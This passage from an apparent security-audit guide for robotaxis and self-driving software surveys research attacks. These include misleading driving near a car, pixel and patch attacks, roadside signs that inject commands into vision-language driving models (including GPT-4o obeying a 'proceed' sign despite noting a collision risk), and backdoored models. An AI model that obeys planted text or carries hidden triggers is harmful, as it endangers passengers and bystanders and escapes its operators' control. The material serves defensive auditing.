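Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming mistake. The other eight came from deliberate caution, which makes them hard to fix. A smaller margin would get the car past the boxes but might cause a collision if the detector misjudged their position. The researchers suggest making the margin depend on speed, which seems sensible because a car at walking pace can safely pass much closer to a box than one at 30 mph.

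PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, while a general-purpose tool that tried random inputs found none in 24 hours. The comparison is biased toward PlanFuzz because the tests started from driving moments in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded. PlanFuzz cannot prove that a planner has no flaws left, and it did not vary the road layout.

All three planners used hand-written rules. An auditor could apply the same invariants to a learned planner, though the search would need a different way to measure how close the planner is to stopping.

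### Misleading prediction with another car

An attacker can also drive a car near the victim in a way that makes the victim's software predict the wrong movement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for such driving. To fake a lane change to the left, their attacker tries to maximize the average error in that direction:

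$$D=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}(p_k-s_k)\cdot u_k$$

Here *p_k* is the predicted position of the attacker's car at future moment *k*, *s_k* is its actual position at that moment, and *u_k* is a unit vector pointing to the car's left. *L* is the number of moments predicted. The attacker may move the car at most one meter from its normal path, so a car driving in the middle of its lane stays in the lane. The car's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration must also stay within the range of normal driving.

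The researchers tested three prediction models on three collections of recorded traffic. The attacks increased the average distance between the predicted and real paths by 167%, and 62.2% of them shifted the prediction by more than half a lane. Sustaining the error was harder. On one collection, 53.6% of attacks on a single prediction shifted it by more than half a lane, but only 22% did so on average over three seconds of predictions.

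Attacks that had no access to the model's internals were about as effective as attacks that did. An attacker only has to choose a few positions on a flat road within narrow limits, so trial and error works well if the attacker can query the model. Paths calculated for one model also raised the error of another in about 90% of cases, though often by much less. Keeping the model secret would therefore give only partial protection.

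In one example, the attacker's car drove alongside the victim and shifted its position by no more than half a meter over three seconds. The average leftward error in the attacker's predicted path rose from 0.18 to 1.27 meters, and that path crossed the victim's. Apollo's planning rules then required braking at 12 m/s², which is harder than most cars can brake on a dry road. The attack was reproduced on Apollo 6.0 in a simulator.

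Nobody in this study drove a real car along a calculated path. The attacker would need to control the car's position to within a few tens of centimeters, probably with software, while predicting what the surrounding traffic will do. An attacker with a car could more easily swerve in front of the victim. Following a calculated path would mainly suit an attacker who wants the recordings to show an ordinary driver staying in lane while the robotaxi brakes for no apparent reason.

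Besides sudden braking, an attack can make the victim leave the road or hit other vehicles, as *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) showed in simulation. The paper used a model of how vehicles move to make sure that a car could really drive the attacker's path.

Map data and training can reduce the problem. One of the models that Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested had 31% less error under attack when it also used a map. A detector based on unsteady acceleration caught 88% of the hostile paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones, which would mean constant false alarms in city traffic. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model on hostile examples, which improved its performance by 46% under attack but reduced it by 3% on normal data.

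### Planners that allow for hostile drivers

Newer research tests planners against opponents that react to them. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) describes software that learns to control one or two other vehicles in a simulation. In one example, two vehicles close in on the planner's vehicle from different sides until it collides or nearly collides. The attacks mainly reduced the vehicle's progress and its time to collision, but hardly changed its scores for obeying traffic rules. An audit that counted only traffic violations would have missed most of the effect. After training against this opponent, the planner reacted earlier and avoided some of the failures.

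A planner that always prepares for the worst becomes easy to stop. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) tries to avoid this by giving a fixed weight to normal as well as hostile behavior. In simplified form, the cost of a plan *a* is

$$J(a)=(1-w)\,C_{\text{normal}}(a)+w\,C_{\text{hostile}}(a)$$

where each *C* is the expected cost of the plan if the other drivers behave that way, and *w* is the weight on hostile behavior. Suppose waiting costs 2 in either case, while continuing costs nothing among normal drivers and 10 among hostile ones. A planner that considers only the worst case compares 10 with 2 and waits every time. With *w* at 0.1, continuing costs 1 and the car goes. Once *w* exceeds 0.2 it waits again, so an auditor should ask who chose the weight and test both an aggressive driver and a harmless one who merely comes close.

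*Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) examines obstacles that an attacker places along a robot's route to make it arrive late. A delivery robot that takes a long detour may still complete its route without error, so an audit of such attacks needs to compare journey times as well as check whether the robot arrives.

### People who stand in front of robotaxis

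People have already used the caution of robotaxis against their passengers. Griffith reported in The New York Times in March 2026 that a man had attacked a Waymo taxi carrying three people in San Francisco that January. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and threatened to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. The car did not move because he was too close. The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line, where they were told the company would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man. He stepped back, and the car drove off.

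Similar incidents have happened elsewhere and for other reasons. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded a taxi for about five minutes, banged on its windows and demanded that the passenger open up. In 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a taxi, exploiting its ability to detect them, and harassed the woman inside. Another man tried to block a car's view by covering its sensors after it had stopped with passengers inside. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (July 2026) described another passenger whom vandals had left trapped and in danger.

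Waymo told Griffith that the January attack was unfortunate but a "rare occurrence," and that its support staff had stayed on the phone throughout. Such attacks may well be rare, but Waymo provided 15 million trips in 2025, so even one attack per million trips would mean 15 a year. The rate could also rise, because the method needs no preparation.

SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asks whether the car should have tried to get away at the risk of hitting the attacker or a pedestrian. A human driver would probably have driven off. But the passenger in Los Angeles said he felt safer without a driver, because a driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

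There are good reasons to keep a car still when someone is touching it. The person might be a friend saying goodbye, a police officer or somebody who has mistaken the taxi for their own. Suppose an attack happens once in a million trips, and a harmless person comes equally close once in a hundred. If the software recognized every attack and mistook only one harmless person in a thousand for an attacker, it would still try to escape from ten harmless people for every real attacker. Attackers could also exploit an escape rule by provoking the car into moving while a bystander was in the way.

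The two aims conflict less if the car may drive away slowly whenever it has a clear path. A man punching a side window doesn't block the road ahead, and a car with free space behind it might be able to reverse. Waymo's reply on the phone suggests a stricter rule, under which anyone near the car can stop it from leaving. A clear-path rule would have helped only some of these passengers, because several people can surround a car. It would also have to account for someone stepping into the path after the car starts to move.

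The operator and the authorities, not the auditor, should decide how much risk to a bystander is acceptable to protect a passenger, and the operator should write that decision down. The auditor can then test whether the car follows it. On a closed site, testers could place soft dummies beside, in front of and behind the car, leave one way out, and record how long the car takes to use it. They should also check that the car stays still when a dummy is touching it on the side it would have to turn toward.

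### End-to-end models

End-to-end models may have no separate planner for an auditor to test. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (*UniAda*, 2026) attacked three models that turn camera images directly into steering and acceleration. They calculated one almost invisible change and added it to every image from a recorded drive. Earlier attacks of this type had mostly targeted steering, but this one also pushed the speed in a chosen direction. Because steering errors can be easier or harder to cause than speed errors, the method keeps adjusting the weight it gives to each.

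The average steering error was 29.2 degrees for one model, 25.6 for another and 3.54 for the third. Average speed errors ranged from 11 to 22 km/h. Because the errors differed so much between models, an auditor cannot assume that a result for one end-to-end design applies to another.

Like other pixel attacks, this one can't be carried out from the roadside, and calculating it requires the model's internal parameters. The tests also used recordings, so a wrong steering command did not change the next image. The results show how sensitive the three models are, but a real car might have corrected itself or drifted further off course. The models are older designs, and the manuscript is dated 2023 although it was posted in 2026.

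Some newer end-to-end planners generate several possible paths, score each one and choose the best. *Off the Rails* describes an attack on the scoring. The planner's choice switches abruptly from one path to another, which makes it difficult to calculate how a small change in the image would affect it. The attack therefore uses a blend of all the paths, weighted by their scores, and looks for image changes that push the blend toward a collision, off the road or into uncomfortable maneuvers. This suggests that auditors log the rejected paths too, because if a safe path was on the list and the car chose a dangerous one, the fault lies in the scoring.

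### Why a sign can act as an instruction

A vision-language model receives camera images and a written task from its developer. Separate parts of the model convert the task and the images into lists of numbers, which a language model then processes together. If an image contains a sign with the word "proceed," the word's meaning can influence the answer in much the same way as the developer's text. Training can teach the model to prioritize the developer's text, but the basic design does not guarantee this.

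A driving model also can't ignore all text, because it has to follow signs such as "road closed" and road workers' handheld signs. It has to determine which text has authority, but a printed sign looks much the same whoever made it.

In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) drew instructions onto images to make models abandon one task for another. The attack worked on GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, in 15.8% of cases. It required a model good at reading text and following instructions, so improvements in those abilities may make a model more vulnerable to it.

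An attacker could also insert instructions into the text that the model receives. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports that a short command to ignore everything else could make a driving model stop doing its task altogether. This attack requires access to the software, such as through a compromised app or voice service, whereas an attack using a sign only requires the car to drive past it.

### Searching for effective signs

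Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched for signs that would make a model give a command the attacker had chosen. In simplified form, their search maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\,g(I_i,\pi))=y_i\big]$$

*I_i* is one of *n* images of a scene, and *g* adds a sign to it with the wording and colors described by *π*. The model *f* receives the changed image and its task *p*. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, *y_i*, and 0 otherwise. The researchers added up the results for many images to search for a sign that would work from different views.

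The researchers chose the sign's wording and color in two stages. First, a language model proposed short phrases, and the researchers showed each one to the target model on a plain, high-contrast sign. The language model used the results to suggest better phrases until there were ten candidates. In the second stage, a program tried many combinations of phrase and color, kept the most successful ones and generated similar combinations. The attacker can query the target model and knows what task its developer gave it, but does not know its internal parameters.

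The researchers tested this on DriveLM, a method that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images before choosing an action. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the signs made the model give the attacker's command in 81.8% of tests on the street images used in the search. The next table shows results for new images and for a small robot car. In the robot test, another vehicle blocked the way, and the attacker wanted the model to tell the robot to drive on.

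| Attacker's command chosen | No sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|
| New street images, GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| New street images, InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle, GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot, sign beside the route, GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle, InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, sign beside the route, InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On the new street images, InternVL, an open model, gave the attacker's answer a third of the time even when there was no attack sign. The signs therefore added only about 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better ability to read text.

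The search raised the success rate, but plain signs often worked without it. In tests on street images where the attacker wanted GPT-4o to continue driving, the full search succeeded in 84% of cases, and the candidate phrases on plain signs succeeded in 66%. An auditor could start with plain signs and use the search only for models on which they fail. Signs in Spanish, Chinese and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in individual examples, so filtering out English commands would not be enough.

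GPT-4o detected the danger but still chose the unsafe action. In one robot test, its output described the vehicle in front, warned that moving forward could cause a collision, and included the words "proceed onward" from the sign. It then directed the robot to go because the sign suggested that this was safe. In one street scene, its output mentioned the pedestrians, but it chose to turn left into their path on the grounds that this followed the traffic signal.

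### What this means for cars in service

These tests do not show that a stranger with a sign could take control of a robotaxi. GPT-4o and InternVL are general-purpose models, and the researchers did not train them for driving or test any car in service. The DriveLM tests used still images, so no car moved in response. The percentages for the robot come from photographs its camera took and do not count collisions. An outsider would also find it much harder to query a robotaxi company's private model or learn its exact task.

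The language model's role in the driving system matters just as much. Waymo's language model gives hints to a faster system, and a separate check can block a proposed path. In two of the CARLA agents described earlier, rules outside the network overruled misleading outputs. But a hint that a road is closed or open could still change the route without breaking any rule. An auditor should compare the car's final path with and without the sign, because the language model's answer alone does not show how much it affects that path.

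*ReasonBreak* (2026) is more relevant to models built for driving. It tested two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, which produces both written reasoning and a path, in system-level simulations. Attacks on the path succeeded in 72% of cases against Alpamayo 1 and 48% against Alpamayo 1.5. Attacks on the content of the reasoning succeeded in 48% to 62% of cases against Alpamayo 1 and 40% to 44% against Alpamayo 1.5. A success means that the attack changed the intended output, not necessarily that it caused a crash.

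The newer version resisted these attacks better but was more vulnerable to attacks that slowed its reasoning, which could matter if the car has to wait for the answer. In some simulations the car drove unsafely even without an attack, and the attack made it leave its lane or the road sooner.

Attacks on language-based driving models can use calculated patches instead of readable words. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) applies such patches to several open-source models that drive by camera, without using the models' internal parameters. Burbano and colleagues had little success with ordinary patches, but they used a different model and a drone-landing task. An audit should test both readable text and patches, since a filter that removes text from images may not remove a patch.

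*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called JackZebra, in which patches on the attacker's vehicle steer a self-driving car to a destination the attacker has chosen. To test for this threat, the tester has to follow the complete journey, because a test that ends after one junction could record a legal turn and miss that the passenger is being taken to the wrong place.

### Telling a planning flaw from a perception flaw

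When a car stops for a box beside the road, the detector may have placed the box in the lane, or the planner may have kept too large a margin. The car behaves the same way in both cases, but the developer has to fix different software. Wan and colleagues mention a video of a Waymo taxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that were not blocking the road. The screen inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspected the planner but could not confirm it. What the screen showed may not have matched the information the planner received.

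In a modular system, an auditor can find the cause by replacing one stage's output at a time:

1. Measure where the objects really were and compare this with the car's recorded list of objects.
2. Replay the same moment with a corrected list. If the car still makes the wrong decision, perception errors are not needed to explain it.
3. Replace the predicted movements with the ones that the test vehicles actually followed. If the decision becomes correct, the prediction was at fault. If it stays wrong, the cause is in planning.

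Small measurement errors can make the result ambiguous. In a lane 2.91 meters wide, for instance, Apollo's margins would leave 2.11 meters between the two boxes, just enough for the car. If the detector placed one box a centimeter too close, the car would stop. The replay with correct positions would point to a perception error, but no sensor is accurate enough to prevent an error that small. The auditor should therefore repeat the replay with small position errors typical of the sensor. If the decision keeps changing, the planner's threshold is too sensitive.

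With an end-to-end model, the auditor may have to change the scene instead. Testers can replace the command on a sign with unrelated words while keeping the sign's size, colors and position the same. If only the command makes the car move, the meaning of the words is probably the cause. If a blank sign has the same effect, the cause is more likely the sign's appearance. Burbano and colleagues' robot test did not separate these explanations, because the comparison photographs left out both the sign and the object that held it.

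Auditors can use the model's written reasoning to help decide what to test next, but that reasoning may not describe how the model reached its decision. If one exact phrase causes the error and similar phrases do not, auditors should consider whether somebody altered the model during training.

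## Testing the software, networks and remote support around the car

An attacker who can change a car's software, or the instructions its operator sends, doesn't need to deceive a sensor. An audit therefore also covers the networks inside the car, the update servers, the maps, the remote staff and the suppliers. Few researchers who study attacks on self-driving cars have examined these routes, and only 11.1% of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed up to 2021 relied on inside access. Two later surveys don't show whether that share has grown, because Zhang and colleagues traced physical attacks through the car, and Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues counted only attacks on deep learning models.

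The low share is a poor guide to the risk. Specialists in ordinary computer security have been breaking into cars since at least 2010, but much of their work involves no self-driving system, so a survey of self-driving research would leave it out.

### What to examine

The table lists seven parts of the service around the driving model.

| Part | What a failure could allow | Evidence to ask for |
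|---|---|---|
| In-vehicle networks | An intruder in the entertainment system reaches steering or brakes | A diagram of every connection, and tests of which messages get through |
| Driving computer | Theft of the model, keys and recordings, or altered driving software | Results from testers who had the computer on a workbench |
| Over-the-air updates | One false or faulty package reaches the whole fleet | Who can approve a release, and a demonstration that a car rejects a false one |
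| Map updates | Cars lose a stop sign or follow a lane that isn't there | The origin of each change, and tests in which map and sensors disagree |
| Remote assistance | Cars get wrong advice, or wait in traffic for advice that doesn't come | A list of what staff can tell a car to do, and tests at peak demand |
| Operator's servers | An intruder tracks passengers, redirects cars or stops them all | A list of fleet-wide commands, who can give them, and access logs |
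| Trained models | A hidden fault appears when the car meets a chosen trigger | The origin of every model and dataset, and tests of every version the car can run |

Where possible, the auditor should observe a protection working as well as read about it. Seeing a car reject an unsigned update is stronger evidence that the protection works than reading a policy that requires updates to be signed.

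### From a Jeep's radio to its brakes

The computers in most cars exchange messages over a shared network called a CAN bus. In its basic form, the network doesn't check who sent a message, so a computer unrelated to the brakes may still be able to send them a command. By 2015 researchers had shown several times that false messages could control a car, but critics objected that an attacker would need close physical access to send them. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, answered that objection by attacking an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee from a distance. According to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, they entered through its touch-screen entertainment system, cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

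Like the Jeep, a robotaxi has a mobile connection, passenger screens and computers that control its brakes, but it has no driver to notice that something is wrong.

The manufacturer had known about the weakness for a year and a half. FCA US (2015) told NHTSA in a chronology that an outside company had found it in a penetration test in January 2014. Somebody had left a communications port open by mistake, and the radio accepted commands through it without checking who sent them. The radio's firewall also let most traffic through. The supplier began work on a fix immediately, and newly built cars had the main improvements from July 2014. Owners of older cars got no fix until July 2015, days before the recall.

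The penetration test found the weakness, but cars already sold went unfixed for another 18 months. FCA US said it knew of no break-in outside research and did not consider the weakness a legal defect, but it agreed to a recall after NHTSA asked for one. An auditor who reads earlier test reports should check how many vehicles on the road still have each weakness.

The recall covered about 1.4 million vehicles, and its two remedies worked at very different speeds. The mobile network provider closed the port remotely, with a nationwide rollout on July 23, 2015, and owners didn't have to do anything. CERT/CC, a center that publishes warnings about software weaknesses, noted that an attacker needed access to that provider's network, so this one change removed the known long-range route. The software fix, which also covered short-range attacks, required a USB drive or a visit to a dealer. NHTSA's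 *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) records its progress:

| Date of report | Vehicles dealt with | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

A robotaxi operator owns its cars and can update them much faster, but it depends just as heavily on its suppliers. In its *ODI Resume* (2015), NHTSA said it would ask the radio's manufacturer whether other vehicles contained similar units. A robotaxi auditor can likewise ask each supplier which weaknesses its other customers have reported.

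### What an intruder can do with the driving computer

*Over-the-Air*, by Nie, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent, described remote attacks on Tesla cars in 2016 and 2017. The 2017 attack reached both the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and the gateway between the car's networks. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) combined access to that computer with tests of Autopilot's behavior on the road.

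The lab reported that an image designed to fool the camera software switched on the windshield wipers, and that stickers on the road led Autopilot into the oncoming lane. It also reported that, after breaking into the Autopilot computer of a Model S, its researchers steered the car with a wireless game controller, even when the driver had not switched Autopilot on.

Tesla replied that the wiper test used a television in front of the windshield, which no driver would encounter. It dismissed the lane test because a driver can take over at any time, but that argument would not apply to a driverless car. Tesla also said it had fixed the main steering weakness in 2017 and released another update in 2018, both before the lab reported its work. The test car ran software version 2018.6.1, which suggests that the first update had not closed every route to the steering, and an auditor would want to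 know which routes remained open.

The steering result is the most serious of the three because the steering system still obeyed the driving computer's commands when Autopilot was off. Auditors can test for this by sending steering commands from the driving computer while automated driving is off and checking whether the steering system rejects them.

Access to the computer can also let an attacker copy the model. He can then use the copy to calculate stickers or signs that fool it, as in a white-box test, and use them against other cars without breaking into their software. An audit that treats theft of the model as only a commercial loss will miss this risk.

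In December 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin showed that they could take full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer by disturbing its supply voltage, given physical access to it, according to the Chaos Computer Club's summary of their lecture, *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023). They could extract code, user data and cryptographic keys. They also recovered a video with location data that a previous owner had deleted (SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'*). The same group had used a similar method on the entertainment system a few months earlier and considered that weakness hard for Tesla to fix (Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*).

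None of this let the Berlin group control a stranger's car remotely. The danger to a fleet depends on what an attacker can access using the contents of one stolen computer. One of the extracted keys is unique to its computer and identifies it to Tesla's servers. A thief who extracts a key unique to one car can impersonate only that car, and the operator can block it, but a key shared between cars may let him impersonate all of them. An auditor should therefore extract whatever they can from one car, then try to use it against a second car and against the operator's servers. The threat model should also include wrecked and resold vehicles, since an attacker can buy one and work on it for months.

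Once an intruder is inside, different kinds of interference leave different traces. In the robot car tests by Nguyen and colleagues, changing the steering command after the network had calculated it caused a large, steady error but almost no extra work for the computer. Delaying or dropping camera images slowed the software noticeably but often changed the steering little. A monitor that checks only for a slow computer would therefore miss the altered commands. Comparing the command the software sent with the one the motor received would catch them.

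### What hacking contests cover

Since 2024, researchers have also attacked automotive products at Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual contest that pays for weaknesses the manufacturer did not know about. The 2025 contest paid $886,250 for 49 weaknesses, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* (2025). The January 2026 contest paid $1,047,000 for 76, according to Childs's report for the organizers, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026). The count also depends on how many teams enter and which products they may attack, so the increase doesn't show that the products became less secure.

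On the first day of Pwn2Own Automotive 2026, teams broke into entertainment systems from Tesla, Sony and Alpine, as well as charging equipment for electric cars, and ran their own code on them (Help Net Security's *Tesla, Sony, and Alpine systems compromised on day one of Pwn2Own Automotive* (2026)). None of the targets in that account is a steering, braking or driving system. At the 2023 Pwn2Own contest in Vancouver, the French firm Synacktiv hacked a Tesla Model 3 remotely, turned off its lights and interfered with the entertainment system, according to Just Auto's *German students hack into a Tesla Model 3*. The lights are closer to a safety function, but turning them off is not control of the car's driving.

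The contests are good evidence that skilled people can get into a car's entertainment system. The Jeep's attackers did that first, then moved from the entertainment system to the brakes. An auditor with limited time can skip the first step by giving the testers control of the entertainment system and asking them to reach the driving computer. If they fail, the result remains useful even if somebody later finds another way into the entertainment system. The same approach works for the charging port and the mobile connection.

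### Updates and maps

A software update can repair or damage every car in a fleet overnight. Developers protect updates with digital signatures, which let the car check that a package came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has changed it since. But an insider with the key, or an intruder on the server that builds the software, can produce a harmful package with a valid signature. Auditors should ask where the developer keeps the key, whether one person can approve a release alone, and how the team would notice if the package it sent out differed from the code its engineers reviewed.

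Testers should try to install three software updates on a parked car: one without a valid signature, one meant for a different model, and an old one with a valid signature. Cars sometimes accept the old update, which brings back the weaknesses that later versions fixed. Testers should also interrupt a genuine update halfway and check that the car either returns to its previous software version or will not drive.

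Operators can limit the damage by updating a few cars first. Suppose an update causes a fault once in 1,000 hours of driving. A trial on 20 cars running day and night gives 480 hours in one day, and the chance of seeing the fault is

$$1-e^{-480/1000}\approx 38\%$$

After a week, the chance is about 97%. If the operator had released the update to 2,000 cars at once, the fleet would have had about two faults an hour. But a trial only finds faults that occur on their own. A malicious package could behave normally until a certain date or signal, and it would pass any trial that ended before then.

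A false map can do similar damage without any change to the software. If cars rely on the map to catch an altered stop sign, deleting the sign from the map removes that protection from every car that downloads it. If the operator updates its map automatically from what its cars observe, an attacker might be able to change the map without breaking into the map server, by keeping a real sign altered for long enough. An auditor should trace one real map change from the first observation to the cars, noting how many independent observations it needed and whether a person checked it. On a test track, testers can load a map with a missing stop sign, a wrong speed limit or a shifted lane, and record whether the car follows the map or its sensors.

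### Trained models with a hidden fault

Developers often start from models that somebody else has trained. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed the risk of this in *BadNets*. They trained a detector for US traffic signs to make an error when a chosen trigger appeared in the image, without changing the network's structure. Security researchers call such a hidden fault a backdoor.

*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) made the fault harder to find by hiding it in one part of a configurable network called a SuperNet. The SuperNets it discusses contain up to 10<sup>19</sup> smaller networks that share parameters. The car runs one of these subnetworks at a time. It might use a large, accurate one while driving slowly through a storm and a faster one in sunshine. An attacker could plant a fault that takes effect only in the storm.

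The researchers created a backdoor by adding a colored square to 10% of the training images and giving those images a false label. With ordinary training, nearly every subnetwork learned the backdoor, so a defender could have found it by testing almost any one of them. Training only the chosen subnetwork helped little, because the others share many of its parameters. The new method also trains the other subnetworks to classify images with the square correctly. It gives more weight to those that differ most from the chosen subnetwork, measured by their structure, the computation they require or the parameters they share with it.

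The paper highlights a success rate of about 99%, but on traffic signs the rate ranged from 75% to 99.6%, depending on which subnetwork the attacker chose. The subnetworks that the researchers checked for comparison gave the attacker's answer at most 17% of the time. Accuracy on normal signs stayed around 95%, so a routine accuracy test would have shown nothing unusual.

To estimate how many subnetworks a defender would have to test, the researchers sampled 1,000 after each of twelve attacks and counted those that reacted suspiciously to the square. If a share *q* of subnetworks react this way, a defender who picks at random needs 1/*q* tries on average to find one. In the hardest case only four in 1,000 did, which means 250 tries. The average over the twelve attacks was 66, compared with one try for an ordinary backdoor. Testing only the average number is not enough for an audit, because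 a defender will often be unlucky. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs to test about 3/*q* subnetworks, or about 750 in the hardest case. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the researchers knew the trigger and could measure each subnetwork's reaction to it, whereas an auditor would also have to discover the trigger.

However, an auditor who has the developer's help doesn't need to pick subnetworks at random. A car uses only those its selection rules allow, and if there are 20, the auditor can examine them all. Oygenblik and colleagues point out that a fault in a single random subnetwork would almost never become active, so the attacker also has to target those the car is likely to run. An auditor should ask for the selection rules first, and a developer could make the audit much less work by removing every subnetwork the car doesn't need.

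The attack requires a lot of access, because attackers must know the network's structure and the rules for choosing a subnetwork, and must be able to influence training. They could get this access by publishing a tampered model that the developer adopts, working for the developer, or breaking into the training servers. The researchers tested image classifiers on standard datasets and added the square digitally, without using a car or driving software. Georgia Tech's press release, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, goes much further and describes attackers gaining control of the vehicle. The earlier tests of complete vehicles showed that misreading a sign falls far short of that.

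Backdoors can also exist outside the vision model. *BADControl* describes backdoors in the controllers that turn a plan into steering and speed. In an adaptive cruise control test, the trigger caused a crash every time, and there were no crashes without the backdoor. A program designed to search for dangerous driving situations found only one crash. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents* uses the movements of other vehicles as the trigger, so a search for suspicious patterns in camera images would not reveal it.

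Because tests can easily miss a backdoor, records of where a model came from matter more here than in most of the audit. The auditor should be able to trace the model on the car back to its training data and to the people who could change the model or the data. For a third-party model, the developer should at least be able to name the source and prove that the file is the one the supplier released. If the developer can't, retraining from trusted data may be cheaper than proving the model is clean.

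### When a whole fleet needs help at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals across the city, and many Waymo taxis stopped in the road. The incident is useful evidence for an auditor even though it was not an attack, because it shows how cars that can each handle a problem alone may fail together when they depend on the same service.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the requests piled up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. The power cut also affected mobile networks, which the cars need to reach remote staff (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi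 risk in emergencies* (2025)). Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault. He called it an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service earlier.

A simple model shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose *c* employees each need *s* minutes to answer a request, and a car drives for *T* minutes on average before it asks again. If cars stand still until they get an answer, the number that can keep moving is at most

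$$M=\frac{c\,T}{s}$$

Imagine a fleet of 1,000 taxis has 12 employees who each need one minute to answer a request for help. If each taxi asks once every two hours, the team could support 1,440 moving taxis, more than the whole fleet. If a power cut makes each taxi ask every 15 minutes, the team could support only 180. The other 820 would stand in the street, each waiting more than an hour. Doubling the staff would still leave 640 taxis standing.

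An attacker could cause the same overload by making cars ask more often or making each answer take longer, and could also disrupt the connection. The attacker would not need to trick any car into a dangerous maneuver, and each request would look legitimate. An auditor should ask the operator for *c*, *s* and *T* on an ordinary day and on its worst day so far, then have it run an exercise with many simulated requests. The most useful findings are at what point the operator stops sending out cars and whether somebody has the authority to make that decision quickly.

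In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman also raised the possibility of an earthquake and argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope. That suggests auditors should test what happens when the traffic signals, the mobile network and remote support all fail together. The cars should be able to leave the road on their own. The test needs more than one car, because Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. Cars in that position might have to move in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff deal with each car separately.

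According to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, Waymo announced a month before the power cut that its remote assistance program had passed an audit by the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, which compared the program with industry best practices. The audit's findings on training and procedures may have been right but still reveal little about how the program would perform on a day when hundreds of cars need help. Anyone who relies on such a certificate should find out how many simultaneous requests the auditors tested.

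Remote staff can also give bad advice, whether by mistake or because somebody has deceived them or taken over their accounts. The harm this could do depends on how much control they have. LexisNexis reports that Waymo's employees answer questions from the car, while other companies give remote staff varying degrees of control. On a closed site, testers can send a car a false answer, for example that a junction is clear when a dummy vehicle is crossing. A car that checks the answer against its own sensors should wait. Testers can also phone the support center posing as police officers and ask staff to move a car.

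The power cut also showed how much an operator can do to its cars remotely. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in groups, according to Smart Cities Dive. It later sent all its cars an update to help them recognize a regional power cut. These measures were sensible, but the ability to send such orders and updates would also be valuable to an intruder. Someone who could send the order to park could shut down the service across a city within minutes, without any knowledge of machine learning.

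Operators need such a command for emergencies, so they can't remove it. They can require a second person to confirm it, limit it to one area at a time and record who gave it. The car should respond by looking for a safe place to stop, never by braking in its lane. An auditor can test the command on a few cars on a closed site, including one in a tunnel or on a simulated level crossing, where an immediate stop would be dangerous.

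## Testing the defences

A developer who learns that an attack works will usually add a defence. An auditor then has to find out whether the defence would stop a determined attacker or only the attack that prompted it. For years there were few defences to test. Shen and colleagues' survey of work up to 2021 listed 63 methods, of which 9 (14.3%) were defences, and all of these either detected attacks or made a model less likely to err. By 2025, Zhang and colleagues could sort defences into seven types, from hardened sensors to cars that check one another's data.

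### Training on attacked examples and filtering images

In adversarial training, developers add attacked images with the correct labels to the training data. Ideally, they would solve

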